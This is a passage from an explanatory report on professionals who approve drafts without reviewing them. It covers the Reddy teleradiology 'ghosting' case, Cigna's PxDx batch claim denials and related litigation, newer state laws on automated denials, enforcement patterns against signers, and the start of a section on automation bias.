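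Night companies had more room to expand within the United States. Greeson, a health care lawyer quoted by Diagnostic Imaging, expected a change in Medicare's requirements to let them collect payment for official reads too. If the night radiologist's report is final, the emergency doctor gets the official answer hours earlier, but nobody has to look at the image again in the morning.

### What a discrepancy rate can reveal

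A hospital can count how often the final read differs from the preliminary one, which gives its discrepancy rate. The number means little unless someone also grades the differences, because many could be trivial. In Voorhees (2013), in *United States of America v. Rajashakher P. Reddy*, a federal appeals court described one grading system, called RADPEER, in which a reviewer looks at an image and scores the earlier report:

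| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report |
| 2 | The first radiologist missed something, but understandably |
| 3 | The first radiologist should have caught it most of the time |
| 4 | A competent doctor would catch it every time |

Even with grading, a low discrepancy rate can mean either that the night reads were accurate or that nobody checked them carefully. If night radiologists make ten serious mistakes in 1,000 scans, a careful morning radiologist might catch eight of them, for a serious discrepancy rate of 0.8 percent. One who signs every draft unread will report a rate of zero. A hospital that sees almost no disagreement should therefore check whether the morning radiologists are opening the images before it concludes that the night reads are accurate.

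### Reddy Solutions

The appeals case concerned Rajashakher Reddy, a board-certified radiologist who owned Reddy Solutions, a teleradiology company in Atlanta. The company issued up to 2,000 reports a day for hospitals and clinics, many of them small or rural. Because it was American, Medicare's rule on foreign services was no obstacle.

Employees called radiology practice assistants looked at images first and drafted reports. They were not doctors or qualified to make a diagnosis, but they cost a fraction as much as radiologists. A radiologist was then supposed to examine the image and sign a report with his or her own conclusions. Prosecutors did not object to the drafting itself, but they said that Reddy usually skipped the examination.

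The Justice Department's *Atlanta Radiologist Guilty of Fraudulently Passing Off Diagnoses Prepared by Non-Physician Employees* (2011) summarizes trial evidence that, between May 2007 and January 2008, the radiologist sometimes logged in only to sign reports and sometimes told employees to sign with his password. Most of the images were X-rays, with some CT scans, mammograms and ultrasounds. According to Ridley's *Teleradiology firm executive convicted of fraud*, the trade term for approving reports without looking at the images is "ghosting."

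Becker's Spine Review's *Georgia Radiologist Arraigned on Fraud Charges* reports that Reddy had already received an $85,000 fine in 2007, after admitting that he had let radiology assistants perform medical procedures in Alabama. His company called the new allegations an administrative issue that had not affected patients. The government presented no evidence of harm to any patient.

In July 2011 the jury convicted Reddy on 32 of 37 counts, including one of falsifying records. That December the judge sentenced him to four and a half years in prison and ordered him to pay a $15,000 fine and $919,000 in restitution, according to the Justice Department's *Atlanta Radiologist Sentenced to Prison* (2011). But in August 2013 the appeals court vacated every conviction and ordered a new trial, because the trial judge had wrongly kept an important defense expert from testifying. The verdict therefore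 no longer counts as proof that Reddy did what prosecutors alleged.

### What the logs missed

The most striking evidence against Reddy came from the access logs of the software that stored the images. His name was on 71,512 reports, but the logs showed him viewing images only 5,840 times. If the logs were complete, he looked at no more than about 8 percent of the studies. Voorhees describes how the defense answered this and the other statistics.

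| Evidence | Prosecution's explanation | Defense's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 5,840 logged views for 71,512 reports | He never opened most of the images | The logs left out images opened through servers at client hospitals |
| Far more reports than the national average | Nobody could physically read that many | He worked extraordinary hours, and many of the images were simple |
| Reports signed one right after another | He signed without opening the image | He was signing batches of reports he had already dictated |

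The defense was right that the logs had a serious gap. They recorded images opened through the company's main server in Atlanta but not those opened through the "spoke" servers at hospitals. The company's own IT director, a prosecution witness, called the logs "junk." Reddy said he had spent a lot of time working at one of those hospitals, Upson in Georgia. Another company radiologist who had worked there had only 64 logged views for about 7,077 reports, or less than 1 percent, which looked much worse than Reddy's record. Yet the Justice Department's *Atlanta Radiologist Indicted for Fraudulent Medical Practices* (2009) notes that the indictment did not allege fraud in reports signed by any other doctor at the company.

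The explanation for the fast signing is also plausible. A radiologist can study an image, dictate a report, wait for a typist to return it and then sign it in two seconds. The judgment came earlier, so it can't be assessed from the time spent signing. The lawyer who approved Bock's debt collection suit in four seconds could not point to an earlier review of this kind. The company's typist testified that Reddy's voice might be on more than 150 dictated reports a day.

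But dictating 150 reports a day would account for only about half of his output. His 71,512 reports over eight months come to about 294 a day, even if he took no days off. Reading all 294 in a 12-hour day would have left less than two and a half minutes for each, including the dictation. That may be enough for a simple X-ray, but he would have had to keep up that pace every day for eight months.

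The gap in the logs also cannot explain the dozens of reports that carried Reddy's electronic signature from times when he was on a plane without internet access. He might have read some of those images before takeoff, but someone else released the reports. When employees share a doctor's password, an electronic signature isn't even proof that the doctor signed the report himself.

Prosecutors also presented testimony that, after the government subpoenaed the records, Reddy told employees to destroy the real logs and produce false ones showing that he, not the assistants, had viewed the images. Although it ordered the new trial, the appeals court called the government's circumstantial evidence "strong."

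The Georgia Composite Medical Board's *November 2014 Public Board Actions List* (2014) includes a public reinstatement order for a doctor with nearly the same name, Rajashaker P. Reddy. The board's *September 2015 Public Board Actions List* (2015) includes an amended consent order for reinstatement under the same license number.

### The excluded peer review

The jury never heard from one expert, Benjamin Sacks, a radiologist who had re-examined 1,060 images from the company's files. He agreed with the signed report in 1,053 cases. Of the other seven, he gave six a RADPEER score of 2 and one a score of 3. Reddy's lawyers argued that relatively untrained assistants could not have been right so often, so a radiologist must have looked at the images. The appeals court found this "highly probative" but accepted that it did not settle the question.

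The trial judge had rejected the study mainly because of how Sacks chose his cases. Software gave him random sets of 50, but he picked from each set himself, partly on what he called a "gut feeling." Up to 70 percent of the material also fell outside the period in the indictment. The appeals court replied that prosecutors could raise these points in cross-examination, and that 336 of the cases fell within the period.

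A bigger weakness is that the study measured how accurate the reports were but not who was responsible for their accuracy. If most of the images were easy and the assistants were good at their jobs, a radiologist who signed their drafts unread would also score well. Prosecutors themselves argued that Reddy handled relatively simple images. To interpret Sacks's result, a jury would need to know how accurate the assistants were on their own. If 5 percent of their drafts contained a mistake but under 1 percent of the signed reports did, somebody must have been correcting the drafts.

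Misreading images is a separate failing, and peer review is better suited to finding it. Kentucky's medical board suspended Anand Lalaji, chief executive of another Atlanta teleradiology company, after a consultant reviewed his patients' charts. According to Radiology Business' *State suspends radiologist CEO's medical license after multiple alleged misreads*, the board alleged that he had interpreted brain studies poorly and missed findings on other images. In the part of the order quoted there, the board did not accuse him of signing reports without looking at the images.

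### Reading the image or the draft

An overnight service and Reddy's company both gave a radiologist a draft and access to the original image, which is more than many signers get. But the radiologist may still not open the image, particularly when the draft is usually right.

Ownership and pay affect how tempting it is to skip looking at the image. A hospital radiologist who does not work for the night company loses little by disagreeing with it. Reddy owned the company whose drafts he was checking, and it saved money by having assistants do radiologists' work. The company paid its other radiologists by the volume and complexity of what they read, which is fairer than a flat fee per report because harder images pay more. However, this led some of them to choose the complex images and leave simpler ones for Reddy, and it did not reward anyone for the extra minute it takes to find a mistake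 in a draft.

Feedback may be the best sign that a second reader is looking at the images. Mike Lowery, one of the assistants, testified about July 4, 2007, when he and Reddy set a company record. According to the logs, Reddy viewed 26 images and signed 253 reports that day. Lowery called the first figure "ridiculous," because Reddy had been "in his ear" all day about hundreds of reports and "hammered" him for mistakes. It is hard to see how Reddy could have found those mistakes without looking at the images. But Lowery's account of one unusually busy day does not show what Reddy did in the other eight months.

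Feedback of this kind also improves later drafts. A night radiologist in Sydney who never hears from the hospital may repeat the same mistake for years, even if the morning radiologist catches it every time. A hospital can keep both versions of each report and send the differences to whoever wrote the draft, or to the developer if an AI system wrote it. The saved versions would also give investigators better evidence of review than access logs, because a correction that depends on a detail in the image is hard to make without opening the image.

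## Insurance doctors who approve denials produced by software

A doctor who approves denials for a health insurer may have little more than billing codes on the screen, whereas a radiologist tempted to sign an unread draft can still open the image. Insurers call these doctors medical directors, and many states require one to review a claim before the insurer denies it on medical grounds. Regulators told ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, that they expect medical directors to examine patient records, read the coverage policy and use their own expertise.

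In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were denying claims in batches without opening the patients' files. Patients sued four months later. Their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) takes its main figures from that reporting, so the lawsuit does not confirm them independently.

### A list of acceptable diagnoses

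Cigna calls the system PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis." Alan Muney, a former pediatrician, developed it with his team after Cigna asked him in 2010 to help find savings. He said his group had earlier built a similar system at UnitedHealthcare. Normally a nurse screened a claim and a medical director reviewed it before Cigna denied it. This process could cost a few hundred dollars, so paying a small bill was often cheaper than questioning it.

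Muney's team listed the conditions for which Cigna would accept each test or procedure. Software compares the procedure on a bill with the diagnosis. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically. Otherwise, the software sends the claim to a medical director, who approves denials in batches with an electronic signature. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds. The patient then receives a letter saying the test or procedure was not medically necessary.

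In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It had been paying for every such test without review. In a company presentation, Cigna estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. It also predicted "a negative customer experience," but added the test.

At $150 an hour, ten minutes of a doctor's time costs $25, so Cigna could have paid for a short review of each nerve test and kept most of the savings. Getting the patient's records would have cost more, and reviews of cheaper tests might have cost more than they saved.

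### 100 hours for 300,000 denials

According to the documents ProPublica obtained, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At one minute per claim, the reviews would have taken 5,000 hours, the work of about 15 full-time doctors over those two months. At ten minutes per claim, they would have required about 150 doctors.

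Three medical directors accounted for most of the denials. The busiest denied 121,000 claims, and the other two denied more than 80,000 and more than 63,000. At the average speed, those 121,000 denials would have taken about 40 hours. These counts come from a spreadsheet with a column headed "PxDx," which former Cigna doctors said showed denials. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about it. The company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared these cases.

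The doctors approved denials in batches, so the 1.2 seconds is an average across the claims in each batch. A doctor may have glanced at a few claims and at none of the others, whereas the lawyer in New Jersey opened Bock's file for four seconds.

### Cigna's account

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete." It set out its defense in more detail in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). Cigna argues that PxDx speeds up payment for covered services and identifies claims that do not meet its published coverage policies. It says a medical director looks at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and "other basic information" from the claim, and can then approve the denial. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gives no other figure in that filing. It also says its letters give patients the specific reason for a denial, the policy it used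 and instructions for appealing.

The company has also said publicly that PxDx is a simple check of the codes on common, low-cost procedures and isn't AI. It points out that the review takes place after patients have received their care. Muney argued more broadly that manual review would require many more medical directors and make medicine more expensive. He said the system was designed to stop payment for care that was unnecessary or even harmful.

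The description of PxDx as a simple tool seems fair, since comparing two codes with a list hardly needs AI. But Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, doubted that its purpose was to approve claims, because Cigna had already been paying them. Cigna says the doctor sees the claim and the policy, but does not mention the patient's medical record. A doctor with only that information can notice that the software has misapplied the policy, but not that the patient had symptoms that justified the test.

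Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His own doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna denied the $350 claim for the test through PxDx. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no previous deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer ruled for him seven months after the test. As the first appeal shows, a doctor can review an individual case and still decide it badly.

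Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials unchallenged. Most people sued over a debt don't contest the claim either. ProPublica gives no figure for how many of the denials were wrong.

### The March 2025 ruling

In the lawsuit, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, the patients made three claims. The first two relied on ERISA, the federal law that governs employee benefit plans. One was that Cigna owed them the benefits it had denied. The other was that Cigna had breached its duty to follow the plans' terms, which promised that a medical director would decide medical necessity. The third claim was that Cigna had broken California's Unfair Competition Law by violating section 1367.01(e) of the state's Health and Safety Code, which allows only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional to deny a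 request for care as medically unnecessary.

On March 31, 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits because none had identified a plan term that entitled them to the service in question. The other two claims had mixed results.

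| Plaintiff | Service that Cigna refused to cover | Breach of duty | California law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samantha Dababneh | Vitamin D test | Survived | Survived |
| Abdulhussein Abbas | Monitoring during back surgery, and later care | Survived | Survived |
| Randall Rentsch | Spinal injections | Survived | Dismissed as too late |
| Suzanne Kisting-Leung | Two ultrasounds | Dismissed | Dismissed |
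| Cristina Thornhill | Genetic test for skin cancer | Dismissed | Dismissed |
| Amanda Bredlow | Fertility treatment | Dismissed | Dismissed |

Drozd dismissed the legal claims of the last three plaintiffs, including the patient the case is still named after, because they could not show that PxDx had been involved. A Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that Cigna had sent none for their insurance claims. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but offered no evidence.

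Rentsch said he had learned about PxDx from ProPublica in 2023, but his own complaint stated that a 2016 denial letter from Cigna mentioned it, so his state claim was too late. His claim for breach of duty survived because its deadline depended on when he actually knew of the alleged violation, and receiving the letter did not prove that he knew.

Cigna argued that it had kept its promise because medical directors used the software and approved or denied the claims. Drozd rejected this argument even assuming that he had to defer to Cigna's reading of its plans, because the promise could not mean that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button." For the same reasons, he found that the patients had adequately alleged a violation of the state law. He added that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on each request allegedly cannot even oversee the algorithm.

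Cigna also argued that ERISA overrode the state law. Drozd disagreed, because ERISA does not override state laws that regulate insurance. He treated a doctor's judgment as part of what the customer buys, and reasoned that section 1367.01(e) changes what insurers may sell, since Californians can no longer accept decisions by unlicensed people or software in return for a lower premium.

A judge at this stage decides only whether the plaintiffs have a plausible legal claim (Courthouse News, *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims*, 2025). Drozd had to assume the 1.2-second figure was true, so Cigna can still win by proving its doctors did more.

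### Three million possible plaintiffs

By August 2026, only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and lawyers had questioned several of its employees under oath. The lawyers were sharing that work with their counterparts in a similar Connecticut case, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*.

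Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked the court on October 30 to let them represent 3 million people. Under the schedule the two sides had proposed, their arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. The court had earlier set the trial for November 30, 2027.

Cigna says a class action would not work because each service has its own coverage policy, some patients appealed and others did not, and many patients who used doctors in Cigna's network should have owed nothing. Those differences matter if the court has to decide which denials were wrong, but less if the violation was that no doctor considered anyone's case individually, because Cigna would then have treated all the patients the same way. With the claim for unpaid benefits gone, the clearest remedy left under ERISA is an order to change how Cigna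 reviews claims. The patients also want Cigna to return money it gained, but Drozd did not decide whether ERISA allows that.

### Speed without forgery or kickbacks

The plaintiffs accuse Cigna of misleading its customers. Their case does not depend on faked examinations, as in the brace orders, or on payments for signatures. The medical directors were Cigna employees who used its software as intended. A former official who helped conceive the program said that some people at Cigna thought it might fall into a "legal gray zone," but that the legal department approved it. The case is therefore an unusually direct test of whether nominal review is itself unlawful.

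Drozd's reasoning suggests that it can be. Neither surviving claim requires proof that a particular denial was medically wrong, just as McNulty's ruling for Bock did not require proof that he owed nothing. But Drozd did not say how much review would be enough. A doctor who spent 30 seconds on each claim but still saw only the codes and the policy would take 25 times as long and might catch few more mistakes.

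Cigna told patients that their tests were medically unnecessary, a kind of decision its plans reserved for a medical director. Its best defense is probably that a doctor adds nothing to a comparison of two codes. If the policy covers a test for six conditions and the bill lists a seventh, a clerk can see the mismatch. That defense would fit better if Cigna had told patients that their doctor had submitted the wrong code. Medicare and Medicaid automatically block payment for some wrongly coded claims, according to ProPublica, but that system does not reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna could similarly have returned mismatched bills for correction, but doctors would have resubmitted many of them and Cigna would have saved less.

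### Newer state laws and Medicare's pilot

The California law in the Cigna case specifies who may deny a request, but not how that person must decide. The state added rules for the decision itself in SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It prohibits software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed professional must decide after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so an insurer cannot avoid it by arguing that its system is only a list of codes.

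A 2025 Arizona law, effective July 2026, requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually and exercise independent judgment. The director may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. The same year, Texas prohibited automated systems from making adverse decisions, even in part. These laws apply to insurers, and separate rules cover doctors and lawyers who use AI in their own work.

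Traditional Medicare, which had required little prior authorization, began a pilot called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for certain services, such as some nerve stimulators and knee operations. Only a licensed clinician may decide that a service does not qualify for payment.

| Rule | Whose decision it must be | Individual review | Stated method | Could a click satisfy it? |
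|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's older rule | A licensed professional's | Not spelled out | None | Cigna argued that it could, and Drozd disagreed on the facts alleged |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed professional's | Yes | Consider the recommendation, history and circumstances | No, but a click could hide a violation |
| Arizona's 2025 law | A medical director's | Yes | Use independent judgment | No, but a click could hide a violation |
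| Texas's 2025 law | Not an automated system's | Not spelled out in the ban | None in the ban | Possibly, if the click counts as a human decision |
| Medicare's WISeR pilot | A licensed clinician's | Yes, for denials | Apply standard, evidence-based procedures | It depends on how closely Medicare checks |

SB 1120 would make a case like *Kisting-Leung* easier to argue, because a doctor who never sees a patient's history cannot have considered it. An insurer could still display the history and let the doctor ignore it, so regulators would need evidence of whether the doctor considered it. State insurance laws also generally do not bind employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves, even when they hire an insurer to process those claims.

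The WISeR companies receive a share of the money Medicare saves, subject to quality measures. They therefore earn more when a clinician confirms a justified denial, but may also earn more from an unjustified one that nobody challenges.

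## How nominal sign-off is detected and who is punished

More than three years after reporters exposed Cigna's batch denials, no court has decided whether they were lawful, but several practitioners who signed brace orders about as carelessly have gone to prison. The table compares how each kind of case was detected, what conduct the law treated as wrong, and who was punished.

| Field | What exposed or proved it | Legal theory | Who paid |
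|---|---|---|---|
| Debt collection suits | A debtor's lawsuit, which brought out the software log, and a federal investigation | Misleading debtors about a lawyer's involvement | Law firms, two partners and a debt buyer, in money |
| Opioid clinics | Prescription counts, undercover work and a medical board inquiry | Unlawful distribution of controlled drugs | Doctors who ran the clinics, with up to 25 years in prison |
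| Online weight-loss drugs | Test purchases and regulators' reading of websites | Misleading advertising and billing | Mostly nobody yet, since companies have received warning letters and one faces a lawsuit |
| Stimulant subscriptions | Press reports, pharmacies' refusals and clinicians' complaints | Unlawful distribution and lying to insurers | Done's executives and some prescribers, while Cerebral gave up revenue |
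| Brace and genetic test orders | Medicare billing data, tips and undercover patients | Lying to Medicare and taking kickbacks | Platform owners and signers, with prison or civil settlements |
| Nurse practitioner supervision | Complaints and board audits | Breaking licensing rules, or lying to an insurer | Supervising doctors, usually through their licensing board |
| Radiology reads | Image access logs and employees' testimony | Defrauding hospitals that paid for a radiologist's reading | One owner, whose convictions an appeals court vacated |
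| Insurance denials | Internal documents that reporters obtained, then a patients' lawsuit | Breaking a promise that a doctor would decide, and violating state law | Nobody so far |

### Finding an unread signature

A single signed document rarely shows that the signer did not read it. In the *Government's Memorandum in Aid of Sentencing* (2025), U.S. prosecutors said that DMERx, the brace-ordering platform, inserted randomly chosen "narratives" into practitioners' notes because its executives knew that Medicare disapproved of templates and that identical orders would trigger audits. An auditor who pulled one order would have seen what looked like an individual assessment.

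Investigators had more success when they looked at many orders together. Cantrell (2020), speaking for the health department's inspector general, credited data analytics, hotline tips and field investigation with exposing the telemedicine schemes. Some orders were so absurd that a non-expert could spot them. Scharmaine Lawson Baker, a Louisiana nurse practitioner, ordered ovarian and cervical cancer tests for men, according to the Justice Department's *Nurse Practitioner Sentenced to 87 Months in Prison for $12M Medicare Fraud*.

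Undercover patients give even better evidence, because the investigators know in advance that the patient needs nothing. According to *Michigan physician sentenced to 4 years in $6.3M fraud scheme* in Becker's ASC Review, Sophie Toya, a Michigan doctor, prescribed braces for agents posing as Medicare patients after speaking to them for less than a minute. This method suits medicine better than law, because a government agency can't easily pose as a debtor with a fake credit card account.

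Software logs are the most precise evidence of review time, but they are seldom the first clue. The business that owns the review queue also owns the logs, so outsiders usually see them only after suing or obtaining a subpoena.

### Money, drugs and mere inattention

Judges in these cases have imposed prison terms only when someone released controlled drugs or took money under false pretenses, usually from a public insurer. When the main problem was a careless review, the result has been a modest payment, a warning letter or an unfinished lawsuit.

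Nominal sign-off can also be punished when the payer is private. Paul DeWeese, a doctor and former Michigan legislator, ran a clinic that gave nerve block injections. Blue Cross Blue Shield, a private insurer, required him to confirm that he had approved the nurse practitioners' work, but he sometimes let other people use his login, according to Insurance Journal's *Michigan Doctor, a Former Lawmaker, Gets Probation for Insurance Fraud* (2016). DeWeese pleaded guilty to a crime involving false documents. Prosecutors wanted prison, but the judge gave him three years' probation. *Former State Representative Paul DeWeese, M.D., Sentenced To Three Years' Probation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Michigan, 2016) reports that he also repaid about $173,000 and surrendered his medical license and DEA registration.

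A supervising doctor who neglects his charts normally faces only his licensing board. DeWeese faced a criminal charge because an insurer asked whether he had signed off, and the answers it received were false. A case is therefore strongest when the signer made a specific claim about his own work and somebody paid because of it. Without such a claim, a prosecutor has to argue about how much review was enough, and courts have avoided setting a minimum.

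Even a case involving money or drugs may not produce a lasting conviction. Reddy's radiology convictions were thrown out because the jury had not heard an important expert, and *Ruan* has made individual opioid prescriptions harder to prosecute. Claims based on inattentive review can also succeed. Bock won with one, and a judge has let two of the Cigna patients' claims go forward.

The pattern probably depends partly on who investigates. Medicare has investigators and a financial reason to catch false claims, but hardly anyone is paid to find out whether a lawyer has read a complaint. The CFPB did that work for a few years, which led to the two most detailed orders on attorney review. The other cases may therefore be weak partly because of a lack of investigation, as well as because of the law.

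### Signers and the people who built the systems

Signers often receive much shorter sentences than the people who organized the work, but signers' sentences vary widely. The table includes Janae Harper and Mark Hill, two nurse practitioners sentenced in Montana. The table's figures for their pay come from the Nashua Telegraph's *Nurses sentenced for defrauding millions from Medicare* (2021), and those for their prison terms come from reporting by Dresser of the Flathead Beacon. The number of braces listed for Toya comes from the Justice Department.

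| Signer | What they signed | What they received | Prison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Hill | More than 7,000 brace orders | At least $124,900 | 9 months |
| Janae Harper | About 7,673 brace orders | At least $94,395 | 12 months |
| David Becerril | Roughly 1,870 orders | About $37,000 | 40 months |
| Sophie Toya | Orders for over 7,900 braces | About $120,000 | 48 months |
| Scharmaine Lawson Baker | Hundreds of genetic test orders | Tens of thousands of dollars | 87 months |

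Neither the number of orders nor the signer's pay explains these differences. Part of the reason may be that Toya and Lawson Baker went to trial, since defendants who plead guilty usually get less time. A doctor in Whitefish, Montana, admitted his part in a telemedicine conspiracy with more than $31 million in false billing and was sentenced to six months in prison and six months of home confinement, according to HHS OIG's *Whitefish Doctor Sentenced For Defrauding Medicare And Other Federal Health Programs* (2024).

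Restitution can be a heavier burden than prison. The court ordered Harper to repay $4 million, more than 40 times what prosecutors said she had earned. She received about $12 an order, while Medicare paid about $560. A nurse practitioner is unlikely ever to repay that much, but she could remain in debt for decades.

On the other side, Gary Cox of DMERx and two other telemedicine executives were sentenced to between 15 and 20 years in prison. Much of the gap is explained by the federal sentencing guidelines, which convert a crime into points and which judges consult but need not follow. Cox started with seven points and received 30 more because the intended loss exceeded $550 million, but only four for being a leader. Other additions brought his total to 49. The scale ends at 43 points, where the recommended sentence is life. The U.S. government accepted that his age, 79, might justify a shorter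 sentence.

Organizers therefore receive long sentences largely because their platforms handled everyone's orders, while signers usually answer for the orders they approved. That is a reasonable way to measure harm, but it is not a finding that signing is much less blameworthy than setting up the platform.

There are several exceptions. Lawson Baker received 87 months, more than the six years that Done's chief executive received. Baker had written books on medical necessity, but she never looked at the results of the tests she ordered, even when they showed that a patient had a genetic variant that increases cancer risk. In opioid clinics, the signer and the organizer are often the same person, so their punishments can't be compared. In the debt collection cases, the CFPB took its penalties from the businesses and two partners, so an ordinary employee who signed thousands of complaints could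 keep his savings and his license.

### Licensing boards, state bars and Medicare

A medical board or state bar can discipline a member for failing to review or supervise work even when nobody lied or lost money, but recent figures suggest that such discipline is uncommon.

The Illinois lawyer discipline agency, the ARDC, opened or reopened 5,586 investigations in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025). Twenty of them, about one in 280, included an allegation that the lawyer had failed to supervise subordinates. None of the 48 formal complaints the agency filed that year made that allegation. A lawyer who signs unread lawsuits could also be charged with incompetence or with filing a frivolous claim, but only one of the 48 complaints alleged incompetence, and none is listed as alleging a frivolous filing.

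Debt collection was the subject of 137 of the year's charges but none of the formal complaints. Some of those charges may lead to complaints later, and many may have had no merit. But the agency depends heavily on reports from people who know that something went wrong. Clients and former clients prompted half of the investigations, and judges and tribunals prompted 35. A debt buyer whose law firm files cheap, successful lawsuits has little reason to report the firm, and the debtor cannot see the firm's review queue.

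The Illinois Supreme Court sanctioned 63 lawyers in 2025. Of these, 54 worked alone or in firms of up to ten lawyers, and only one worked in a firm of 11 to 25, the size of Pressler & Pressler. Most of the formal complaints alleged fraud or deception. Others concerned client money or neglected cases, which a client is likely to notice.

Medical boards seem to follow a similar pattern. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 3,938 new cases, of which 72, or just under 2 percent, were mainly about supervision of staff or of clinicians such as nurse practitioners. The board took 230 adverse public actions that year, and its list of causes has no category for supervision. Some supervision cases may be counted among the 99 actions over quality of care or the 36 over medical records, and others may have ended in one of the board's 459 private letters of concern.

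Evidence from two other states is weaker. The Texas Medical Board (2025) disciplined 24 physicians at its June 2025 meeting and did not name supervision as a ground, but for several of the orders it gave only the procedure used, not the grounds. Pennsylvania's board opened 3,678 cases in 2025 and revoked one license, and 28 people surrendered theirs, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State. These figures do not separate supervision from other misconduct, but they show how rarely a board revokes a license, its most severe penalty.

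In the 2020 telemedicine operation, Medicare acted against roughly ten times as many signers as prosecutors did. The U.S. Secret Service reported charges against 86 people, including more than two dozen licensed medical professionals. Medicare revoked the billing privileges of another 256 professionals at the same time, according to the Justice Department's *2020 National Health Care Fraud and Opioid Takedown* (2020).

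Medicare can revoke a doctor's enrollment without proving a crime to a jury, and it already has the billing records. Revocation does not by itself cancel a state license, so the doctor may still be able to treat patients with other insurance. But a doctor who was selling signatures on Medicare orders loses the authority to sign them.

### The wait for a penalty

Harper signed her last brace order in July 2019 and was sentenced about two years later. Lawson Baker signed her last order that October. A jury convicted her in July 2025, and she was sentenced in June 2026, nearly seven years after she stopped. Cox committed his crimes from 2015 to 2019, was indicted in 2023, and was sentenced in December 2025.

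Civil cases can be just as slow. Four and a half years passed between the complaint against Bock and the CFPB's order against the firm. If the Cigna case stays on schedule, a jury or judge will consider the company's 2022 denials in late 2027. Bar investigations take less time once someone complains, but of the investigations that Illinois litigation staff closed in 2025, nearly 30 percent had lasted more than a year.

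Authorities can stop a scheme long before they punish anyone. The brace takedown of April 2019, for example, came four years before Cox's indictment. But a practitioner deciding whether to sign off on a queue will probably see more colleagues being paid for signing than going to prison for it.

Prosecutors argued in Cox's case that long sentences deter fraud because white-collar criminals calculate their gains and risks. But they also pointed out that he had earlier testified in a federal health care fraud trial in California and so already knew how serious the crime was, which counts against their argument. A faster penalty, even a much milder one, might deter signers more than a severe one six years away.

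### What enforcement leaves out

The number of cases is very weak evidence of how common nominal sign-off is, because it can depend on how many cases investigators have time to pursue. For example, two professions might have 10,000 signers each, with 50 who sign without reading in one and 5,000 in the other. If investigators have time for only the 20 worst offenders in each profession, both will have 20 convictions.

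The cases that reach court are also unusual, because investigators choose people who signed thousands of orders, prescribed to the dead or ignored explicit warnings. A doctor who reads every second file, or gives each one a minute of partial attention, will rarely appear in a press release. Neither will an honest reviewer who rejects a tenth of the queue, and nobody knows how many such reviewers there are.

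Settlements add less information than one might expect from how many there are. Hanna admitted nothing, and most of the Michigan doctors who settled over brace orders paid only what they could afford, so the amounts may reflect their finances more than the quality of their reviews. The Cerebral case is more useful as evidence because the company accepted a detailed statement of facts.

### Did the license protect anyone?

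One interpretation is that licensing failed in these cases because some practitioners sold their signatures. The requirement exists to stop bad orders before they take effect, yet thousands went through for $10 to $20 each. Refusals by careful practitioners made little difference. The signatures may even have made things worse, since Medicare paid for orders that it might have questioned if they had come straight from a telemarketer. Billing data and tips, rather than the licensing requirement, eventually did much to end the schemes.

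The other interpretation is that licensing worked, but late. Many of the sales calls came from overseas, where American police could not easily reach the callers, but the signers were in places like Montana and Michigan, with real names, licenses and homes to lose. The signers also stated in the orders that they had assessed the patients, which gave prosecutors a simple lie to prove. If that statement had not been required, selling an unnecessary brace to a willing customer might have been just aggressive marketing. The 256 revocations also depended on Medicare being able to tell who had signed each order.

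The second interpretation is convincing for Medicare orders and controlled drugs, where someone keeps central records and has a reason to search them. It is much less convincing for debt lawsuits and chart review, where signers are just as identifiable but hardly anyone checks. Even in the Medicare cases, the signature was more useful as evidence afterwards than for prevention. It may have prevented more than the court records show if fear of losing a license led many practitioners to turn the work down, but refusals such as ignoring a recruiter's email aren't recorded.

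## How well people check a machine's work

Most of the signers who went to prison had barely looked at what they signed. But a conscientious signer who reads every draft can still approve a mistake. This is a particular danger with AI drafts because they are fluent and often right. Researchers have tested how often trained people, mostly doctors, notice the mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation. It differs from approving work without reading it, as Laksonen did when he approved brace orders in 18 seconds. He usually hadn't opened the records, so he had no contradictory information to disregard. It also differs from reasonable trust, such as letting a program settle a doubtful point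 when it has been right in 995 of its last 1,000 drafts, even though it will occasionally be wrong. People show automation bias when they accept a wrong answer that they would have rejected without the machine's suggestion. To measure it, researchers therefore need to know how well the same people, or similar ones, do unaided.

### Following a wrong suggestion

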